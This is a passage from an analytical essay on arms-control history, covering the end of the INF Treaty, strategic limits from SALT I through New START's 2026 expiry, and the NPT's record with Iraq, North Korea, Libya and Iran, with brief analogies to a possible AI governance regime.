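Later in 2019, President Putin announced that Russia would not deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. He invited the United States and its allies to do the same, but they refused because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Their objection was reasonable, since the offer would have let Russia keep an advantage it had gained by cheating. Putin tried to answer it in October 2020 by proposing mutual inspections in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and at the sites in Romania and Poland. The United States later said it was willing to discuss transparency, but it withdrew from the talks because of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

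Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. It cited Typhon's deployment to the Philippines and its use in exercises in Australia (Liang, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, 2025). It also cited American plans to station missiles in Germany from 2026 (Millennium Post, *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium*, 2025).

The moratorium had not stopped Russia from developing such weapons. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Simon Cleobury, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggested that the strike might not have happened if Washington had agreed to a moratorium. That seems optimistic, because Russia had broken a binding treaty on the same class of missiles, and the moratorium was a voluntary promise with no verification.

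The American government has said that Russia based the Oreshnik on the RS-26, a missile whose tests had exposed a gap in the treaty. Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in 2012 and then twice over about 2,050 kilometres. The treaty classed a new ballistic missile by the longest distance it had flown in a test, so one flight beyond 5,500 kilometres could put the RS-26 outside the ban. When senators raised this possibility in 1988, Reagan's officials told them that the treaty did not prohibit it, although the State Department later said that a missile tested at long range in a different configuration might still fall under the treaty. The United States never formally accused Russia of a violation over the RS-26.

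Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, used satellite images to identify a likely Oreshnik missile base at a former airfield near Krichev, five kilometres from the Russian border. He and his colleagues estimated that the missile could probably fly around 3,500 kilometres with several warheads. Belarus's leader, Alexander Lukashenko, announced that month that an Oreshnik system was on combat duty in the country. In September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that a Russian brigade equipped with the missile was in Belarus, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*. The newspaper counts three known Oreshnik attacks on Ukraine, the latest in May 2026, all without nuclear warheads and with minimal damage.

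### Did cheating or competition end it?

The dates partly support the view that cheating ended the treaty. Russia developed, tested and deployed the 9M729 missile while the treaty was in force, and the United States left after failing to get the missile removed. As late as December 2017, the Trump administration still called the treaty a pillar of international security. If Russia had then destroyed the missile, an American withdrawal would have been much harder to defend to NATO.

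But the United States stayed in the treaty for more than four years after it declared the violation. Its defence secretary, Jim Mattis, said in 2017 that the 9M729 missile gave Russia no significant military advantage, although by October 2018 he called the situation untenable. Moscow did not want the INF Treaty enough to give up the missile, though it had eventually given up the Krasnoyarsk radar.

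Competition from countries outside the treaty helps to explain why Russia broke it. Ivanov complained in 2007, a year before the first tests that the United States identified. Russia was also worried about NATO's conventional weapons and planned missile defences in Europe. Perkovich argues that a party may cheat when the military balance has shifted against it since it signed, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. Russia could have withdrawn lawfully, but by cheating it may have hoped to delay an American response while it finished the missile.

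China was outside the treaty for all 31 years, so its freedom to build these missiles cannot by itself explain why the treaty ended when it did. China's growing missile force mattered more as American planners focused more on Asia. The deployments since 2019 fit this explanation better for the United States than for Russia. The US Army sent Typhon to the Philippines and its new hypersonic missile to Australia. Russia had complained about Iran, Pakistan and China, but it used the Oreshnik against Ukraine and based it in Belarus.

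Most likely, competition weakened both countries' interest in the treaty, and Russia's cheating then gave the United States a reason to leave that its allies would accept. If so, better verification might have exposed the 9M729 sooner but would not have made Russia want the ban. The treaty was in force for 31 years, but Russia began testing the missile after 20 and deployed it after 28.

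## Limits on long-range nuclear forces, from SALT I to the end of New START

Strategic forces are the long-range land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers with which the United States and Russia can strike each other's territory directly. Five successive agreements limited them. Unlike the ABM and INF treaties, which had no end date, each of the five had a fixed term, so the limits could last only if the two governments kept replacing the agreements.

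| Agreement | In force | Main limits | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | October 1972 to October 1977 | A freeze on missile launchers near existing numbers | Expired; both sides kept observing it |
| SALT II | Never | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | The United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| START I | December 1994 to December 2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Expired |
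| Moscow Treaty | June 2003 to February 2011 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each by the end of 2012 | New START replaced it |
| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Expired |

### From SALT I to the Moscow Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, which was meant to freeze the number of missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a fuller agreement. It did not limit warheads, and both countries were learning to put several on each missile, so they could add thousands of warheads without breaking it. A compute limit could fail in a similar way if developers learned to build more dangerous systems with the same amount of computing.

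When the agreement expired in 1977 with nothing to replace it, both governments said they would keep to its limits while they negotiated. They signed SALT II in June 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, which never took place. Both countries largely observed the SALT II limits anyway until 1986, by which time the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it. President Reagan then ended American observance, citing Soviet violations.

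SALT II was therefore never legally in force, yet its limits held for about seven years during a very hostile period. Albertson (2025) notes in *Life After New START* that there was little confidence at the time that this would last. The limits were easier to keep because they were close to the forces each side already had, and neither had to give up much.

START I was more ambitious, requiring large cuts and on-site inspections. The two presidents signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved and left strategic weapons in four new states. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to join the treaty and give up the weapons on their soil, but bringing them in delayed its entry into force until December 1994. The parties could have extended START I after its fifteen years, but they let it expire because they were already negotiating New START, which took effect fourteen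 months later.

The Moscow Treaty was in force during those fourteen months, but its ceiling did not apply until 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to end. It had no inspections of its own and, as Albertson points out, relied on START I for verification. From December 2009 to February 2011, then, no numerical cap was in effect and no inspectors were visiting. The gap seems to have done little harm, since both governments expected a new treaty soon and neither was trying to build up its forces.

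### What New START limited

New START let each country deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800 in total. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the wider cap was meant to prevent breakout, because a country with many spare launchers could expand its deployed force quickly after leaving the treaty.

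Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry, so independent estimates of deployed warheads tend to be higher than the official ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives an American total of 1,419 under the treaty's rules in September 2022. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 1,770 were deployed in February 2026, out of a stockpile of around 3,700. The higher figure does not show that the United States broke the limit, because such counts include weapons stored at bomber bases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*.

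Each country could carry out up to eighteen inspections a year at the other's bases. The two governments also exchanged data on their forces, notified each other of changes, shared some telemetry (the signals a missile sends back during a test flight) and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, dealt with disputes. The rules were detailed enough to specify that inspectors could bring "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

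Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that without inspections, intelligence agencies give wider ranges when estimating the other side's arsenal, and cautious commanders ask for more weapons to cover the worst case. On this view, verification helps keep numbers down even when nobody is cheating.

Albertson says that policymakers limited the treaty to ten years, with one extension of up to five, because they expected a new agreement to replace it, as had usually happened before. He blames the failure to replace it on Russia, which he says refused to engage seriously on American terms under presidents of both parties. This is one side's account, and it doesn't establish whether Russia could have accepted those terms. The United States wanted to limit Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which far outnumber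 its own, while Russia wanted to limit American missile defences.

### How New START declined

New START nearly expired in 2021. In late 2020 the first Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia would accept new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and agreed with Putin on the full five-year extension about two weeks later, just before the deadline.

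By then inspections had already stopped for good. When Putin announced Russia's suspension of New START in February 2023, he said that Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks would have to include France and Britain. Neither demand concerned American compliance. Isachenkov (2023), in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, reported that a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing all information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the two countries still shared standard launch notifications in 2026.

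The State Department concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limits after suspending its participation in New START. In its report for 2024, it judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of that time. A few extra warheads would make no military difference to a force of 1,550. The American assessment relied on satellites and other remote methods, which could rule out a large violation but could not determine whether there had been a small one.

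According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington and Moscow usually tried to keep nuclear negotiations separate from their other disputes, because they thought nuclear war was too dangerous to let the talks depend on the general state of relations. Russia no longer accepts this separation. It was never complete, and the record is discouraging. The Soviet war in Afghanistan stopped SALT II from taking effect, and the war in Ukraine led Russia to suspend New START.

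### The expiry

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the American government never formally replied. In the treaty's last days, negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Kremlin confirmed those discussions and American officials did not. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no agreed limits of any kind.

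Trump said that day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty that can last long into the future". The next day in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, complained that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of its novel systems, and had not covered China. He also pointed out that the United States had warheads in storage that it could deploy if the president decided to.

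There was a reasonable case for declining Putin's offer. Albertson had predicted a year earlier that informal limits would be unstable, because Russia would be tempted to threaten to break them whenever it wanted American attention. He also thought inspections could not continue without a binding treaty, since Russian secrecy law would forbid sharing the information and the United States would not willingly host Russian military inspectors. Some experts also see no use in limits that cannot be verified.

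The case for accepting the offer seems stronger. The United States could not have added many warheads to its missiles within a year, so the promise would barely have constrained it. Its satellites would probably have detected a large Russian build-up. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for New START, told a Senate committee that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if the United States ignored the offer and began to expand. The offer might have achieved nothing, but the United States gave up a year of mutual restraint for nothing in exchange.

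### How fast the arsenals could grow

The quickest way to deploy more warheads is to load stored ones onto existing missiles and bombers, which specialists call uploading. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 available weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500 warheads, but loading them would take many months because each submarine has to return to port. Land-based missiles could carry up to 400 more, but loading them would require a lot of money and staff, and putting missiles back into empty silos would take several years. Russia could add perhaps 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers.

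If both countries did all of this, their deployed forces could nearly double, which the Federation of American Scientists considers highly unlikely. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, gives a similar estimate and warns of a dangerous arms race. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026), however, argues that neither country needs to act quickly, because both are more confident than they were in the Cold War that they could retaliate after an attack. Albertson thought competition was already under way before the treaty ended and would look more like a ten-kilometre race than a dash.

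The slower prediction is easier to believe, mainly because American factories and shipyards are struggling to replace old missiles and submarines on schedule. But there are signs of preparation. Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the United States had closed to comply with New START, with work allowed from March 2026. According to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, NBC reported in August that the Pentagon was studying a nuclear strategy with more emphasis on short-range weapons, which New START never limited.

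Neither government now has to tell the other how many warheads it deploys. Russia has promised to respect the old limits for as long as the United States does, but it is now hard for either country to check whether the other is staying within them. The estimate of 1,770 American warheads dates from the month the treaty expired, so it doesn't reflect any later changes.

### Talks about talks

Relations did not improve much in the months that followed. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington for the treaty's end in an interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). This was misleading because the treaty did not permit a second extension, although the United States did ignore the informal alternative. In August, six months after the treaty expired, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant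 that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

By the autumn the Kremlin sounded more eager for talks. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on 28 September that they should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In October Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear reductions with Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in November.

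The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint statement, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. In the last, they affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. All three governments had endorsed the statement about nuclear war before. The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on limits. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

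His aide Yuri Ushakov later said that diplomats would continue the work but had not scheduled any three-way consultations on nuclear risks (Life.ru, *Ушаков*). A three-way meeting at this level was unprecedented and might eventually produce results, but there is less negotiation now than when START I expired in 2009.

### The demand to include China

The American government gives China as its main reason for not simply restoring the old limits. China has roughly 600 warheads, more than twice as many as five years ago, and the Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030. American planners worry about having to deter Russia and China at the same time. A treaty that held American forces at 1,550 deployed warheads while China's grew would look worse to them every year.

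China replies that the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads and should cut first. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated in February 2026 that China would not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage, and urged the United States to respond positively to Putin's offer. The United States tried to bring China into talks in 2020 and failed. The two governments held one round of nuclear talks in November 2023, but China suspended them in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

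It is also unclear what a treaty with China would limit. Equal caps at New START's level would let China more than double its arsenal, which the United States would be unlikely to consider a success. If China's caps were lower, it would have to formally accept inferiority. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States might offer to give up the more ambitious parts of its Golden Dome missile shield, but there is no sign so far that Washington would agree.

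Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia* argues that the United States may have to expand some of its forces first, because China may negotiate only when other countries' weapons seriously threaten its security, as the Soviet Union did after NATO deployed missiles in Europe in the 1980s. Albertson objects that this strategy worked under unusual conditions, with a reforming Soviet leader and a much larger American defence industry, neither of which exists now. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, asked the Council on Foreign Relations why anyone would expect Russia and China not to increase their forces in turn.

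Trump said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China, but by February his officials were proposing multilateral talks. Russia wants the British and French arsenals considered. Each government can give a sensible reason for adding another country to the talks. But even a two-party treaty was hard to renew, and insisting on three or five parties at the start may result in no treaty at all.

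### Was there half a century of restraint?

When New START expired, many observers, including Knox and the Federation of American Scientists, said that strategic forces were without limits for the first time since 1972. An article in Just Security, whose author supported New START and its extension, calls this historically inaccurate. SALT I was a temporary measure, SALT II never took legal effect, and no binding treaty capped strategic forces from the late 1970s until START I entered into force in 1994.

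Just Security is right on the legal point. Binding caps were in effect for about 35 of the 53 years between the start of the SALT I Interim Agreement and the end of New START: 5 under SALT I, 15 under START I and 15 under New START. The longest gap between caps lasted 17 years.

The claim of continuity is stronger if it is about behaviour, because the United States and the Soviet Union mostly kept to the SALT limits from 1977 to 1986. Counting those years brings the total to about forty-four and leaves a gap of eight years before START I. The claim is stronger still if any nuclear arms treaty between the two countries counts, because the ABM Treaty was in force from 1977 until START I. But the ABM Treaty did not stop either country from adding thousands of offensive warheads during that period.

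Just Security also argues that treaties follow geopolitics rather than override it. Large, verified cuts came when the Cold War was ending, and on this view New START could not survive the return of open rivalry. This explanation fits START I well but SALT less well, since the two governments agreed on the 1972 freeze in the middle of the Cold War and observed SALT II through some of its worst years. Hostile governments can evidently keep modest limits for a while, but deep cuts with inspectors may need better relations.

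If the record is one of continuous restraint, it suggests that short agreements can add up to a long-lasting limit, provided that governments keep renewing them. But in 1977, 2009 and 2026, an agreement whose caps were in effect expired with no successor ready. Informal restraint covered much of the first gap, and the second was short because negotiators were already at work and signed New START four months after START I expired. The gap that began in 2026 has so far lasted ten months, less than either of the others. It is therefore too early to say that strategic arms control is finished, although nobody is negotiating an agreement to close the gap.

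If the record is a series of separate episodes, the case for lasting limits is weaker, because each treaty held for fifteen years at most and the next one depended on political conditions whose timing nobody could control. A government that wanted only to slow an arms race could accept this, since the treaties that followed the long gap reversed much of the growth during it. A permanent AI regime meant to stop anyone from ever building a dangerous superintelligence would have less room for gaps, because a later agreement might come too late to undo what someone had built in the meantime.

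## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 to the present

The NPT is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. In 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. China tested a bomb the next year. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the test surprised both superpowers and led them to create the treaty together. The treaty has been in force for 56 years, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons.

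### The bargain

A country counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. Under the text printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, these five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them, and accepts inspections by the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

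In return, the non-nuclear members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that can share it promise to cooperate. All members must also negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. According to *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a study of statements at the treaty's conferences, the drafters included this duty because few people at the time expected other countries to renounce nuclear weapons for good while a handful kept theirs. The duty to negotiate has no deadline, whereas the ban on acquiring weapons applied as soon as a country joined.

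Members also gain some assurance that their neighbours have accepted the same ban. For a country that doesn't want a bomb, this may matter more than the technology.

Each member without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors check the declarations using cameras and seals. The agreement does not forbid a country from enriching uranium, which can fuel a power station or, if enriched further, be used in a bomb. A member can therefore legally get close to building a weapon and then withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice.

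The treaty's division between the five nuclear-weapon states and all other members is very hard to change. An amendment needs the support of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, could in practice join only by giving them up.

### From 25 years to no end date

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. West Germany, Italy and some other industrial countries were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons permanently before they knew how the inspections would affect their industries. They compromised on the initial 25-year term, after which a majority of members would decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods.

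This clause favoured continuation. It did not include the option of ending the treaty at once, and it let a majority bind every member without any parliament having to ratify the treaty again. A country that disliked the result could still withdraw, but it would have to act alone.

At the 1995 conference in New York, the United States, Russia and their allies pressed for an indefinite extension. Many developing countries preferred a series of fixed terms, since each renewal would give them another chance to demand disarmament. Canada collected signatures from more than a hundred countries, a clear majority, in favour of indefinite extension. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a vote that would leave a resentful minority, so he assembled a package of decisions, which the members adopted without a vote on 11 May.

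As part of the package, governments promised to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and to negotiate a ban on producing material for bombs. The nuclear-weapon states promised to work to reduce their arsenals, and members promised to strengthen the conferences held every five years to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Arab governments disliked making a permanent commitment while Israel stayed outside the treaty. To win them over, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

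Most of these promises remain unfulfilled. The test ban has not entered into force, negotiations on bomb material have made almost no progress, and there is no Middle East zone. The American and Russian arsenals did shrink a great deal after 1995. But the countries that wanted fixed terms were right to worry about losing leverage. An early draft at the 2026 review conference included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but negotiators later removed or weakened that passage, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Still, no country has left the treaty over the unkept promises.

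### Iraq and undeclared sites

Iraq was a member of the treaty and accepted inspections, but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators discovered that Iraq had a weapon design and, by CSIS's account, about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test.

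Inspectors had concentrated on whether countries' declarations were correct and had made much less effort to check that they were complete, so a country could hide a programme by not declaring it. Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's board affirmed that the agency had to look for undeclared material too. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that this voluntary agreement gives inspectors more access to information and sites. By the time of the CSIS analysis, 133 countries had concluded an Additional Protocol.

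The IAEA could make these changes because the treaty leaves the details of inspection to separate agreements. If the drafters had written the procedures into the treaty, members would probably still be using the old ones. But the problem came to light only because of a war, and the changes did not fully fix it. The IAEA largely missed a secret reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

### North Korea's disputed withdrawal

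North Korea joined in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors then found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

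That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

Many governments rejected this reasoning, since Article X does not mention pausing a notice and resuming it a decade later. Some also doubted that a country could escape responsibility for its existing violations by leaving. The members have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The UN still counts North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties, while the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years?* (2026) lists it as outside the treaty.

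The legal dispute made little practical difference, because North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and went on to build an arsenal. CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, and suggests that North Korea wanted the inspectors gone before it rushed to build a bomb. This is evidence that inspections are an obstacle, but it also shows that they can do little once a government is willing to expel the inspectors and accept the consequences. The treaty stayed in force for its other members despite this failure.

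### Libya and the countries that never joined

Libya had a secret nuclear weapons programme and bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, it renounced the programme and let the IAEA verify that it had stopped. It stayed in the treaty.

Sanctions and the recent invasion of Iraq probably influenced Libya more than the treaty did, but the inspection system gave Libya a recognised way to prove its compliance. In 2011, Western air strikes helped rebels overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that Libya had been tricked into disarming.

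Other countries joined the treaty in the 1990s. South Africa joined in 1991, after building six bombs and dismantling them. China and France followed in 1992, and Argentina and Brazil later in the decade.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so their arsenals do not breach the treaty. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by tightening their export rules, but in 2008 they made an exception for India. The exception gave India much of the civilian nuclear trade that the treaty offers to members without nuclear weapons, while letting it keep its own. This weakened the treaty's bargain, although no member has since left in the hope of getting the same terms.

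### Iran

Iran hid an enrichment programme that became public in 2002, and the IAEA's board first reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the attacks. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). A second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026.

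Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The agency believes more than 200 kilograms survive at one site, but it cannot verify this.

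On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the step as largely symbolic because Russia and China, which voted against it, could veto any sanctions.

Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to leave the treaty. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) reported a withdrawal bill on 28 March. One backer cited the treaty's supreme-interests clause, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. The bill also supported new partnerships with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology, presumably to replace some of what Iran would lose by leaving.

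Lawmakers submitted another bill to leave the treaty after the September referral. *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, in Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to the Lebanese group Hezbollah, reported that Iran's national security council secretary Mohsen Rezaei had reaffirmed the policy of not building nuclear weapons. It said he had also called withdrawal a possible response to American and Israeli threats.

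The calls to leave spread in November. State-run Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) said they now included one from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that lawmakers were also discussing a change in nuclear policy. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, told the Fars news agency that parliament could pass an exit law very quickly once the top leadership decided to leave.

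Another proposal would withdraw Iran from the treaty automatically if anyone attacked its nuclear sites. Its sponsor argued that parliament has trouble meeting after an attack, according to ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی*. The treaty would still require three months' notice, which Iran had not given by early December.

Iran's complaint has some merit. Two nuclear-armed countries bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards, and some Iranians claim that information from the inspections helped the attackers. But Iran had concealed nuclear work for years and had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations normally need. A country in Iran's position might reasonably wonder whether admitting inspectors makes it safer. Leaving the treaty, however, would look like preparation for a bomb and might invite another attack, which helps explain why Iran has so far only threatened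 to leave. It could still do so, as North Korea did ten years after first giving notice in 1993.

### The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026

Members hold a conference about every five years to review how the treaty is working. They normally adopt a final document only by consensus, so one country can block it.

In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, one of the unkept promises of 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

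The main dispute at the 2026 review conference was about Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to 8 to seek agreement. He dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on safety at Zaporizhzhia. The United States insisted on keeping a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the statement and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Viet did not put the text forward, so neither country had to block it openly.

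The five nuclear-weapon states also quarrelled over one another's arsenals, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final version no longer mentioned a successor to New START, which had expired three months earlier. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), by the end many of the treaty's traditional supporters did not care whether the weakened text passed.

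The failure to agree on a document does not end or suspend the treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after the conference that all the legal obligations remain. Only four of the eleven conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, produced an agreed final document on the treaty as a whole. The 1995 conference extended the treaty indefinitely but could not agree on a review of how well it was working. The agreement in 2000 did not prevent North Korea from announcing its withdrawal less than three years later.

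Elbahtimy thinks it is a mistake to take comfort from this. The conferences had never before failed three times in a row, and he argues that a treaty's strength depends on whether its members still accept its authority and invest in it. His concern is reasonable, because the conferences are one of the few ways to adapt a treaty that is nearly impossible to amend. Viet said that the treaty's machinery had not been updated for some 26 years. The treaty can stay in force without agreed documents, but its members will find it harder to respond together to new problems.

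### Did the treaty slow the spread?

Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, but the treaty may not be the reason. Countries choose whether to join, and those with no interest in a bomb give up the least by joining. If mostly such countries joined, members would seek nuclear weapons less often than non-members even if the treaty had no effect, a problem researchers call selection.

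CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 earlier statistical studies, of which 6 found less proliferation among treaty members and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu then tried a different design in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* Their unit of comparison was one country in one year. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its other characteristics, then matched members with non-members that looked very similar and compared their behaviour.

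The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members of the treaty and 1.14 per cent for members, a nearly sixfold difference between countries that otherwise appeared similar.

However, the matching can account only for characteristics that researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that ambition. If such governments were more likely to stay out of the treaty, the estimate would exaggerate its effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, though a smaller one could still have inflated their estimate.

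The data are also thin. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change the results. Almost every country has now joined, so the comparison relies heavily on the treaty's early decades, when many had not. This makes it weaker evidence of the treaty's effect today.

Sceptics think that forces other than the treaty mainly limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep nuclear weapons from their own allies. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon a weapons programme. States also have reason to hold back because a programme takes years and can bring sanctions or an attack.

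CSIS replies that superpower collusion cannot explain why the treaty kept gaining members after the Cold War. This is a good objection to the Soviet half of the argument, but the American alliances outlasted the Cold War and may still matter a great deal. The explanations are also hard to separate, because inspections can reveal a programme early enough for sanctions or threats to stop it, and the prospect of sanctions gives a government more reason to fear inspections. The treaty has probably reduced proliferation, but perhaps by much less than the sixfold difference suggests.

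### Erosion or resilience

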